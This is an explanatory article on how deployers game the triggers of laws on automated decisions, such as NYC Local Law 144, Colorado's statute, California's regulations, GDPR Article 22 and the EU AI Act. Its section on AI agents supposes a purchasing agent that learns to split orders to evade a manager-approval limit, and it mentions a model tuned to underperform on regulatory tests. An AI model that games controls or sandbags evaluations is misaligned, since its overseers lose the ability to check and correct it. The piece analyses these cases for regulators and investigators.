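# Threshold gaming around rules on automated decisions

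## What threshold gaming is and the ideas needed to study it

Threshold gaming means changing an automated system, or something it does, so that it falls just outside a rule while the effect the rule targets stays much the same. This is possible because laws on automated decisions apply only when some condition, called the rule's trigger, is met. The trigger might be that the company earns more than a set amount, or that the software's output carries enough weight in the final decision.

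New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), for example, covers hiring software whose score or recommendation an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish the results.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for a job. Its software scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the 200 highest scorers get interviews. The score alone decides who gets an interview, so the law applies. The employer then adopts a written policy that gives equal weight to the score, a recruiter's rating and years of experience. The implementing rule, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), generally covers a score that is one factor among several only if it outweighs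 each of the others. Under the new policy the score doesn't, so the audits stop. But the recruiters see the score before they give their rating and mostly follow it, and nearly all the applicants have similar experience. As a result, 190 of the 200 people who would have got interviews under the old procedure still get them.

It is debatable whether the law still covers this employer. According to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review, the rule likely covers a tool only if its output is "the most significant or only factor" in the decision. An employer given that advice could point to its equal weights. A regulator could reply that the score is still the most significant factor in practice, despite the weights in the policy document.

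The employer here is a deployer, the organisation that uses an automated tool to make or inform decisions, as distinct from the developer that built it. The distinction matters because inspecting the software would not settle the argument. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under the New York law, and they point out that "assisting" is a feature of the hiring process and its people, not of the technical system. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another, even if both rent the same model from the same vendor.

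### Counting cases around a cutoff

Avoidance is easiest to see when the trigger is a number. Suppose another made-up law requires an audit, costing, say, $40,000, of any deployer whose tool screens 10,000 or more people a year. The number of people screened is the running variable, the quantity that determines whether the rule applies. A deployer that goes from screening 9,999 people to 10,000 takes on the full $40,000 at once. A cutoff where the total cost jumps like this is a notch. Economists contrast notches with kinks, where only the slope changes, as when each further dollar of income is taxed at a higher rate. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews research on both, which began with taxation and has since spread to other fields.

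If enough deployers would rather stop at 9,999 than pay the $40,000, the counts might look like this (the figures are invented):

| People screened in a year | Number of deployers |
|---|---|
| 7,000–7,999 | 48 |
| 8,000–8,999 | 45 |
| 9,000–9,999 | 63 |
| 10,000–10,999 | 19 |
| 11,000–11,999 | 35 |
| 12,000–12,999 | 33 |

Away from the cutoff, the number of deployers falls by about three from each band to the next. On that trend, the band just below 10,000 should have about 42 deployers and the band just above about 39. The actual counts are 63 and 19. The excess on the cheaper side of the cutoff, just below 10,000, is called bunching.

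The 19 deployers who stayed just above the line are realistic too. In a frictionless model no deployer would stay there, because screening slightly fewer people would save the whole cost of the audit. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) notes that in real data some cases remain where the model predicts none, and bunching at kinks spreads out around the cutoff. A spread-out bump is therefore normal, and the lack of a sharp spike does not show that nobody responded to the rule.

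Chile has a real notch of this kind, because firms there that employ more than 19 women must fund childcare for their female employees. *Men, women and capital* (Escobar, Lafortune and Tessada, 2024) found firms bunching at the threshold, particularly where enforcement was stronger. Sometimes the favourable side lies above the cutoff. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (Tokdar, Sen and colleagues, 2025) examined about 20,000 proposals that company managers put to a shareholder vote, where passing typically takes 50 per cent. Many more passed narrowly than failed narrowly. Both findings concern firms, not automated decisions, so they are only analogies for AI deployments. They give good reason to expect a response to a cutoff, but they are not evidence that one has happened.

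### Four responses to a rule

Bunching shows that cases have collected on one side of a threshold, but not what the firms did to get there or whether anyone is worse off. The employer in the hiring example had four options, and only one of them is gaming.

| Response | What the employer does | What happens to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | Keeps using the score to pick interviewees, commissions the audit and publishes it | The score still decides, but they can read how the tool treats different groups |
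| Ignoring the rule | Keeps using the score in the same way and publishes nothing | The score still decides, and they cannot check it |
| Honest redesign | Cuts the score's real influence, for example by having recruiters judge applicants without seeing it, or drops the tool | The risk from the score falls |
| Gaming | Rewrites the weights on paper while recruiters go on following the score | The risk stays about where it was, and the law arguably no longer applies |

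The difference between redesign and gaming is whether the score still determines who gets an interview, which is a fact about the hiring process. Motive doesn't reliably distinguish them, because both employers may only want to save the audit fee.

The line between gaming and plain breach is harder to draw. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study a closely related idea, "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count a behaviour as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and makes economic sense compared with complying. Whether a behaviour complies with the letter of the law is often disputed. If a court held that the score in the New York example was still the most significant factor, the employer would have been breaking the law all along.

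Yew and colleagues apply their tests to the EU's AI Act, and one tactic they describe resembles the hiring case. A firm adds a human "veneer", a person placed between the model and the outcome, so that it can argue the system no longer acts with any real autonomy. The extra person may not reduce the risk, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice. This is a prediction about what firms could do, since the Act is new and Yew and colleagues say there is little documentation so far of firms responding to it this way.

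The record is thin partly because outsiders can rarely tell the responses apart. An applicant who searches an employer's website for the audit will find nothing whether the employer ignored the law, redesigned its process or gamed the trigger. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the same problem across 391 employers. In late 2023, 155 students searched these employers' public pages for the documents that the New York law requires. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study gives seven possible explanations for a missing document, including that the employer has no such tool, has never heard of the law, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or has complied but put the report somewhere hard to find.

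Asking the employers helped only a little. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but a firm with no scoring software and a firm that had rewritten its weights the month before would both give that answer. One of the other three gave a more useful reply, saying that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This choice is a redesign in the sense used here, because it entirely removes the tool's risk for New York applicants, yet the firm's website could look just like that of a firm breaking the law.

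A second source of data can sometimes separate the responses. French companies take on extra duties at 50 employees, such as setting up a works council, and far more of them declare 49 employees on their tax returns than declare 50. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the same head-counts from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer staff than they had rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent right at the threshold. Many of these firms had grown past 50 and kept declaring 49. In the terms of the table, they were ignoring the rule and hiding this with a false number, so anyone who relied on the tax returns would have thought they had stayed small. Economists had often interpreted the spike as firms refusing to grow, and one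 estimate based on that interpretation put the cost of the duties at 3.4 per cent of GDP.

The Chilean firms seem to be a different case, although the two countries' charts have much the same shape. Chilean firms with exactly 19 women also had more capital per male employee than firms just above the threshold, which suggests they changed how they produced things, not just what they reported.

### Triggers that are numbers and triggers that are phrases

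Numerical triggers include revenue, the number of people affected, and the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class once its training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such triggers can still be gamed. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that stays under the limit and performs nearly as well, or could spread the training over so many devices that the total becomes very hard to measure. But the limit and what counts toward it are clear, so an investigator who can get the counts can look for an unusual number of cases just below the limit.

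Other triggers are phrases, such as a "significant effect" on a person or "substantial assistance" to a decision. These are harder to study because no company records how substantially a score assisted a decision, so there is no data to plot. The cutoff also has no agreed position. One lawyer may think a tool is safely outside the rule once a recruiter signs off on each result, while another may want proof that recruiters often disagree with the tool. Their clients would stop at different points, so even if every deployer in a city gamed the phrase, their cases would not cluster in one place. The French method also fails here, because there is no equivalent of the payroll file to compare with what the employer declares.

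The party with the most to gain also usually decides whether a system is covered. Groves and colleagues found that the New York law gives employers almost total discretion over whether their systems are in scope, and that jobseekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test for this reason before the rule became final. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

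Rewording the phrase to look like a number does not solve the problem by itself. New York's rule does this in part by testing whether the employer gives the score more weight than any other factor. But the employer writes the weights, and in the opening example the written weight was a third even though the score almost entirely determined the outcome. To study a worded trigger, an investigator therefore has to create a measure of the score's actual influence, for instance by changing the score on some test applications and recording how often the decision changes.

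Phrases such as "significant effect" have one advantage for a regulator over numerical limits. A deployer is less certain that it falls outside the rule, so a cautious one may comply when it doesn't have to. With a limit of 10,000 people, a deployer can stop at 9,999 and be certain that it is outside.

### The deployer and the AI agent

In all these cases people read a rule and rearranged something in response. An AI agent, which is software that carries out a task by choosing its own series of actions, could produce the same pattern without anyone planning it.

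Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $500 at a time without a manager's approval. Its developers train the agent with a reward for completing orders quickly, and approval takes a day. Orders that need no approval therefore earn more reward, and over many rounds of training the agent learns to place a $900 order as two orders of $450. This is called splitting, which means dividing one action or system into parts that each fall below a trigger although the whole would not. The trigger here is a company's internal control rather than a law, but the same ideas apply. Order size is the running variable, the day's delay is the notch, and the purchase log would show bunching just under $500.

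An investigator needs different evidence for a deployer than for the agent. With a deployer, it helps to know what the rule would have cost, who proposed the change and when. No memo will explain the agent's orders, so the useful facts are what the developers rewarded in training and whether the pile-up moves when the company moves the limit. If the company raises the limit to $800 and orders start to collect just under $800, the agent is responding to the limit. If the orders stay where they were, the supplier may just sell a lot of things for $450.

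The two can also mix. Yew and colleagues describe how a developer could tune a model to underperform on the tests that would put it in the EU's stricter class. The poor results would come from the model's own behaviour, but the developer would have chosen them. If a company discovers that its purchasing agent learned during training to split orders, and leaves it running, keeping that behaviour is likewise the company's choice.

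## Finding where each law draws its line

A trigger such as "materially influences a consequential decision" sets two thresholds, one for how serious the decision is and one for how much the tool contributes to it. The law applies only if a tool's use meets both. Software that picks the music in a gym makes the whole decision, but the decision isn't serious enough. Refusing a mortgage is serious enough, but a spell-checker run over the refusal letter contributes too little to that decision for the law to apply.

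The questions should be kept separate because a firm would have to change different things to avoid the law on each. To avoid it on seriousness, the firm must move the tool to another decision or present the decision as minor. To avoid it on contribution, the firm can leave the tool where it is and add a person, a second factor or a new policy document, as the employer in the opening example did. Most of the argument is about contribution, because lawmakers usually list the serious decisions by name, such as hiring, lending and housing, but describe the tool's part in them with a phrase.

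Six laws matter most here. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 and California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The others are New York City's Local Law 144, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the tool must contribute | Status |
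|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Screening people for hiring or promotion | Its output is the only factor, outweighs each other factor, or overrules the rest | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Starts 1 January 2027; detailed rules still in draft at the October 2026 hearing |
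| California ADMT regulations | Jobs, education, housing, lending, health care | It replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Final; start 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The decision rests "solely" on automated processing | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The same as the GDPR | No meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
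| EU AI Act, Article 6 | Listed uses, including recruitment | Assumed, unless the developer can claim an exemption | Law since 2024; the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone these duties |

### New York City

New York's law covers only some employment decisions. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's list of frequently asked questions, explains that screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer cannot avoid the law by leaving the final choice to a manager. But a "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific position, so the law does not cover software that scans a bank of résumés to decide whom to invite to apply. An employer could let software choose 500 people from a database of 20,000, tell only those 500 about the job, review the ones who respond without software, and owe no audit.

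The job must also be based at an office in the city at least part of the time or, if fully remote, be associated with an office there. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

On contribution, the department's 2023 rule sets out three situations in which a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Any one of them is enough:

1. The employer relies only on the tool's simplified output, such as a score, tag, classification or ranking, and considers nothing else.
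2. The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions it drew from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The opening example depended on the second situation. The third covers a score that has a small official weight but also works as a veto. If a policy gives the score 10 per cent of the total but rejects everyone who scores below 40, whatever the recruiter thought of them, the output overrules the recruiter.

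The FAQ describes coverage more loosely than the rule does. It tells employers to comply if they use a tool to "substantially help" them assess or screen candidates, and it doesn't mention weights. Someone alleging that an employer is covered should argue from the rule, since the FAQ refers readers to it for further guidance.

According to one secondary account, the city amended its rules in June 2026. The city's FAQ dates from June 2023, so it is too old to confirm or rule this out. Anyone judging an employer's conduct after June 2026 should check the definition in the current Rules of the City of New York before relying on the three situations above.

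### Colorado's statute

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect. It applies to decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven areas, and it expressly protects job applicants. It also covers prices and other terms that are likely to materially limit someone's access.

The tool must "materially influence" the decision. This means its output must be "a non-de minimis factor", or one large enough to matter, and must also affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, recommending a result or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

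The second part ends by including any output that otherwise meaningfully alters "how" a decision is made. A regulator could use that phrase to argue that a score counts even if the same person would have got the job without it, because the recruiter spent her time on the high scorers. A deployer would point to the statute's words "affects the outcome" and answer that the outcome did not change.

Several exclusions narrow the law further. One covers tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for a human to review in administrative processing. Another covers systems used to summarise or present information for human review, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. A third covers narrow procedural tasks and data processing, with a similar condition about predictions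 and inferences.

Because of the proviso, a deployer cannot rely on the word "summary". If a tool condenses a CV to "twelve years in sales, three employers, fluent Spanish", the result looks like a summary. If it adds "strong candidate, may leave early", it has drawn an inference about the person. The state's draft rules support this reading, since they define "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the tool reaches. They don't obviously cover a summary that offers no opinion but leaves out the applicant's best job.

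General-purpose chatbots have a separate exclusion. It applies only if the provider's acceptable-use policy prohibits using the generated content in consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for such decisions.

Offering people a human review does not take a tool outside the Colorado statute, because the review is a remedy that applies only to tools already covered. After an adverse outcome, the deployer owes the person "meaningful human review", but only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

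### The Colorado presumption

The statute allows the Attorney General to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) proposed two versions, Standard 1 and Standard 2, and asked the public which to adopt.

Both contain the same presumption, which shifts the burden of proof to the deployer. It applies where the tool limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces something like a score, rank, recommendation or prediction. The output must then meet three conditions:

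- It concerns the individual whom the decision is about.
- The decision-maker reviews it before or during the decision, or the deployer uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees.
- It is consistent with the outcome.

Under the last condition, the presumption applies separately to each decision. If a tool gives an applicant 25 out of 100 and the recruiter rejects her, the presumption applies. If the recruiter interviews her anyway, it doesn't apply to that decision, although it may apply to the decision about the next applicant.

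The standards differ on which factors are too small to count, and so on what the deployer must show. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor is not de minimis just because others mattered more. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before the output was available, or never saw the output. It can also show that something else determined the outcome, such as a documented minimum grade average that it applied to everyone.

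Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", which may be the case if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. The notice lists four things to show in rebuttal: that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, that she had the authority to decide on that basis, and that she understood the subject well enough to do so.

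Suppose a recruiter sees a score of 31, reads the CV for ten minutes and turns the applicant down. She would have trouble meeting Standard 1 because she saw the score before recording a judgement of her own. Under Standard 2, her employer can point to the ten minutes, her experience, her authority to invite the applicant, and gaps in the CV that are consistent with a rejection. All of that can be true even if she would have invited the same applicant had the score been 80. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, compared both standards with current workflows and concluded that Standard 2 would make it easier to assert that a technology falls outside the Act.

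The state chose Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice in comments for the US Chamber of Commerce on the interim draft of 6 October. According to those comments, Rule 6.1 keeps the presumption, including the condition that the output match the outcome, to which the Chamber still objects. The grounds for rebuttal now include hard cut-offs that the deployer applies consistently, independent review of substantial information, and other evidence created at the time.

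Even so, the law initially covers most scoring tools. In August, Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect coverage of any tool that ranks or scores people, whichever standard the state adopted. Standard 2 changes how easily employers can later argue that their tools aren't covered. EPIC, a privacy organisation, raised the same problem from the consumer side, telling the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

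Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, indirectly suggests that an automated score weighted equally with other factors, which causes so much trouble in New York, would count as a material influence in Colorado. In its example of the notice that a deployer must send after an adverse outcome, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. An employer owes that notice only if the tool materially influenced the decision. The example appeared alongside both standards, and it fits the wording of Standard 2, because a factor with the same weight as the others can hardly have played a significantly smaller role than they did.

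It is less clear who the deployer is when an outside vendor runs the tool. The department acknowledges in its notice that the Act doesn't explicitly deal with this, and asks, for instance, who should carry the duties when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result.

### Whether Colorado can enforce it yet

Until the Attorney General adopts final rules, the presumption is only a proposal, and only the statute's two-part definition is binding. The state's rulemaking page, Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, says the office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027. That deadline comes from the parts of the statute on notices and consumer rights. The statute says only that the Attorney General "may" adopt rules on "materially influence". Crenshaw, writing on the day of the hearing, expected the final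 text shortly before the law takes effect.

A lawsuit further complicates the start date. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the earlier Colorado law. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case and told xAI to request a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement while the case continues, within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under that law or any law that replaces it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the court also ordered Colorado not to open investigations under the earlier act into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended.

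If the state adopts its rules in the last week of December, xAI's request would be due in late January 2027, and the ruling would come later. A deployer could therefore have duties from 1 January that the state cannot yet investigate. According to Crenshaw, the Attorney General's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. So a lack of enforcement in early 2027 will not be evidence that the law didn't cover a particular company.

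### California

California's regulations build on the state's privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, so they apply only to businesses that law covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the law covers a business that has annual gross revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The revenue figure is approximate because the state had not published the 2027 adjustment when he wrote on 20 November.

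These numbers measure the whole business, not the tool. A company with $20 million in revenue, 30,000 customers and no trade in data is outside the regulations even if its software rejects every job applicant without human review. Colorado's act has no such exclusion and also covers nonprofits.

For a business that is large enough, the question becomes whether the tool replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. It does so if the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, a reviewer must meet all three parts of a test:

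1. The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. The reviewer reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A person who clicks "approve" on a list of names fails the second part. But someone who analyses each case and agrees with the tool every time could pass all three, because the test has no minimum rate of disagreement. The test covers what reviewers know, what they do and what they are allowed to decide, but not whether their decisions would differ without the tool.

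Human review therefore helps a deployer much more in California than in Colorado. The required kind of review takes a tool outside California's definition of ADMT, whereas under the Colorado drafts similar facts help to rebut a presumption, and the deployer must still show the output was not a substantial factor. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained to the Colorado regulators that their threshold was significantly lower than California's. It asked them to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act where a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output.

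California normally requires businesses to offer people a way to opt out of a covered tool or to appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, businesses are exempt from this requirement if they use the tool solely to assess a candidate's ability to perform in the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The law otherwise still covers the tool, so applicants are still entitled to a notice beforehand and to information about how the tool was used.

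### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Refusing someone a job is easily significant enough, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

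Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance they adopted when the GDPR was new. They wrote that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

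The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the figure to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency gave her the score and outlined its method but would not disclose the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

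If the Court of Justice had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it took no decision, perhaps nobody would have owed her an explanation under Article 22, because the bank that did take the decision didn't have SCHUFA's formula. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. One of its reasons was that the narrower reading would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in people's protection.

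The court looked at how the score is used rather than at the formal division of work. It didn't define "strongly" or give a percentage, and the facts were at one extreme, since the bank nearly always followed a poor score. The case also involved two separate companies, so when an employer runs the scoring software itself, a lawyer can argue that the ordinary question applies, which is whether the employer's own recruiters have any real influence.

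In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal kept the word "solely", so the argument over contribution would continue under the new text.

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK test remains close to the EU's, but the restrictions on solely automated decisions are looser. Unless sensitive data such as health or ethnicity is involved, organisations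 may generally take these decisions if they tell people, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention.

### The EU AI Act and the exemption that leaves a record

The AI Act approaches the matter from the other end. It lists uses that count as high-risk, among them software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and treats a system built for such a use as covered from the start. Article 6(3) then lets some systems out if they pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

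- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever description it fits. Most hiring software therefore can't qualify for the exemption, because scoring how well someone would do a job means evaluating that person. Adding a recruiter doesn't change this, since classification under the Act depends on what the system does and is intended for.

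The provider, roughly the developer in the terms used here, decides whether to claim the exemption. If it does, it must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use, and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires it to register itself and the system in an EU database, stating the ground it relies on and briefly summarizing its reasons. None of the other five laws requires a company to file anything when it thinks it is outside the rule. An authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to circumvent the Act.

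That register would be very useful for detecting avoidance, but the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would delete the duty to register exempted systems and keep only the duty to document them. It would also postpone the high-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A missing entry is therefore not suspicious in itself. An investigator should first check Articles 49 and 113 in the current consolidated text for whether the duty exists and when it begins.

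### One hiring process under six laws

The differences are easier to see with a single employer. This one is invented. It has $60 million in revenue, so California's size thresholds don't exclude it, and it hires in New York, Denver, Los Angeles, Dublin and London with the same software. It could use that software in three ways:

- **Score alone:** the top 200 scorers get interviews, as in the opening example.
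- **Equal weights:** the employer switches to that example's three-factor policy, and recruiters still see the score first and mostly follow it.
- **Plain summary:** the software condenses each CV to half a page of facts, with no score or opinion, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview.

The answers below are interpretations of the legal texts, not rulings. The Colorado answers assume that the final rules resemble the drafts, and the AI Act answers assume that the high-risk duties already apply.

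| Law | Score alone | Equal weights | Plain summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Outside on paper, open to dispute | Outside |
| Colorado | Covered | Probably covered | Probably outside |
| California | Covered | Outside if recruiters really analyse each case | Outside |
| GDPR | Covered | Open to dispute | Outside |
| UK | Covered | Open to dispute | Outside |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Possibly exempt, with a documented assessment |

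All six laws cover a score that decides the outcome alone. They differ on a score that is weighted equally with other factors, and each law makes a different fact decisive. In New York, the dispute is still over whether the score's written weight or its actual effect counts. In Colorado, the presumption applies because the score is about the applicant, the recruiter sees it and the outcome usually matches it. The employer's best reply is that its recruiters also read the CVs, but its own formula gives the score as much weight as any other factor.

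California's regulations don't cover the tool if recruiters understand the score, weigh it against the rest of the file and can depart from it. Recruiters who copy the score into their rating are not analysing anything, so the tool is then covered. Under the GDPR and the UK act, how often recruiters follow the score would be important evidence, though neither law sets a cutoff. The AI Act's test does not depend on how recruiters use the score.

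The plain summary falls outside the rules nearly everywhere, which seems right if the recruiter reads it critically and can open the full CV. Under the AI Act, its developer might describe it as preparatory work, but would have to be sure that selecting facts about someone's career doesn't count as profiling. If the developer later adds a line rating each applicant's fit, Colorado's exclusion for summaries and the European exemption probably no longer apply. The tool could still fall outside New York's law if the employer doesn't give the rating more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule the recruiter.

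A change that helps under one law can hurt under another. Suppose the employer keeps the equal weights but makes recruiters record their ratings before they see the score, and a spreadsheet then combines the three numbers and picks the top 200. The recruiters' judgement is now independent, the kind of evidence that counted under Colorado's Standard 1. But the score still makes up a third of the total and can decide who gets an interview, so it is hard to call it de minimis under either standard. In California the employer may be worse off than before, because nobody now reviews or analyses the score. On a literal reading, the process therefore fails the test of human involvement, even though the recruiters' views count for more than they did.

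## Working out how a deployer could move outside a rule and whether it pays

Someone who suspects a deployer of gaming a rule can start without inside information, by working out which changes would have taken the tool outside the rule and whether any of them would have cost less than complying. The answers show whether the deployer had a reason to game the rule and which records to ask for, though they don't prove that it did so.

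### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort the possible moves under the EU's AI Act by the part of the law each one targets. They leave out plain breaches because every move must pass the three tests of "avoision" given earlier.

Some moves would take a system outside the Act's scope. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a developer could have an AI model label each case, have a simple rule-based program turn the labels into a result, and then argue that the product is traditional software. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI-washing". It would help less in California, where the definition doesn't depend on whether a tool counts as AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency told a commenter that its rules cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making.

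A firm could also avoid a rule by claiming an exemption. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a firm could present a commercial project as research and later use the results in its products. The Act also has exceptions for open-source releases, which a firm could claim while withholding the parts that would make the release useful to others.

In the remaining moves, a firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. Software for education is high-risk, so a firm might release the same software as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. It could avoid those duties by steering the model with written prompts instead of retraining it, even if the effect is the same.

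Few cases have been documented under the AI Act, so Yew and colleagues often rely on precedents from other fields. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues also accept that some of the moves they describe may fail once courts interpret the Act.

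### Five ways to change a hiring process

Five moves matter most for rules on automated decisions. Each resembles something an honest employer might do, so an investigator needs records to tell the two apart.

| Move | Honest change it resembles | Records it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a human layer | Giving trained staff the time and authority to decide | Sign-off times, staffing budgets, job descriptions |
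| Showing a summary in place of a score | Switching the scoring off | Release notes, old and new screens, scores still in the database |
| Lowering the score's stated weight | Adding factors that really separate applicants | Dated versions of the policy, past applications to re-rank under both formulas |
| Dividing the system among vendors | Buying specialised tools from different firms | Contracts, invoices, logs of data passing between tools |
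| Restricting uses by contract | Blocking the forbidden use | Terms of use, sales material, customer lists, support tickets |

Lawyers openly recommend adding human review to automated tools. An article in the National Law Review tells businesses that with enough human involvement, their use of these tools can fall outside California's definition and they can "thus avoid the burdensome compliance activities". An employer can follow that advice honestly, but doing so takes staff time. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications takes about 167 hours, while spending ten seconds on each takes less than three. If an employer says it has added human review but its recruiters' hours haven't changed, it should have to explain how.

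In one variant, the human decision-maker is outside the EU. The AI Act covers a foreign system if its output is used in the EU, but Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could send the output to staff abroad, have them make the decision, and argue that only a human decision reached the EU. The Act's preamble weakens this argument because it extends the law to output intended for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention.

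Replacing a score with a summary may change only what the recruiter sees. A vendor could replace "82 out of 100" on the screen with half a page of text, while the software still calculates the 82 and uses it to decide which facts to mention or which candidate's summary appears first. An investigator should therefore ask for the database as well as screenshots.

Colorado's statute will help a little, because it requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include version numbers and changelogs. But it defines a deployer as someone who deploys a *covered* tool, so a company that thinks its new version is outside the law may also think it needn't keep records of that version. Records from before the change should survive, and so should the vendor's records if the vendor still sells the scoring version to other customers.

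A lower stated weight reduces a score's influence only if the other factors vary. If a formula gives a third of the total to experience and every applicant gets 70 out of 100 for it, experience cannot change anyone's rank. An investigator can check this by running the old and new formulas on the same past applicants. In the opening example, 190 of the 200 interviews would have gone to the same people under both formulas. If an employer had added a work sample on which high scorers often did badly, the two lists would be quite different.

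A deployer can avoid a rule that applies to each output separately by dividing its system. Suppose an employer in New York gives a software score 60 per cent of the total weight and a recruiter's rating 40 per cent. The law applies because the score outweighs the rating. The employer then replaces the score with three, for skills, personality and a video interview, each from a different vendor and each worth 20 per cent. The recruiter's rating now has the largest weight, so on a literal reading no score outweighs every other factor, although software still accounts for 60 per cent of the total. The city could argue that the three scores should be added together.

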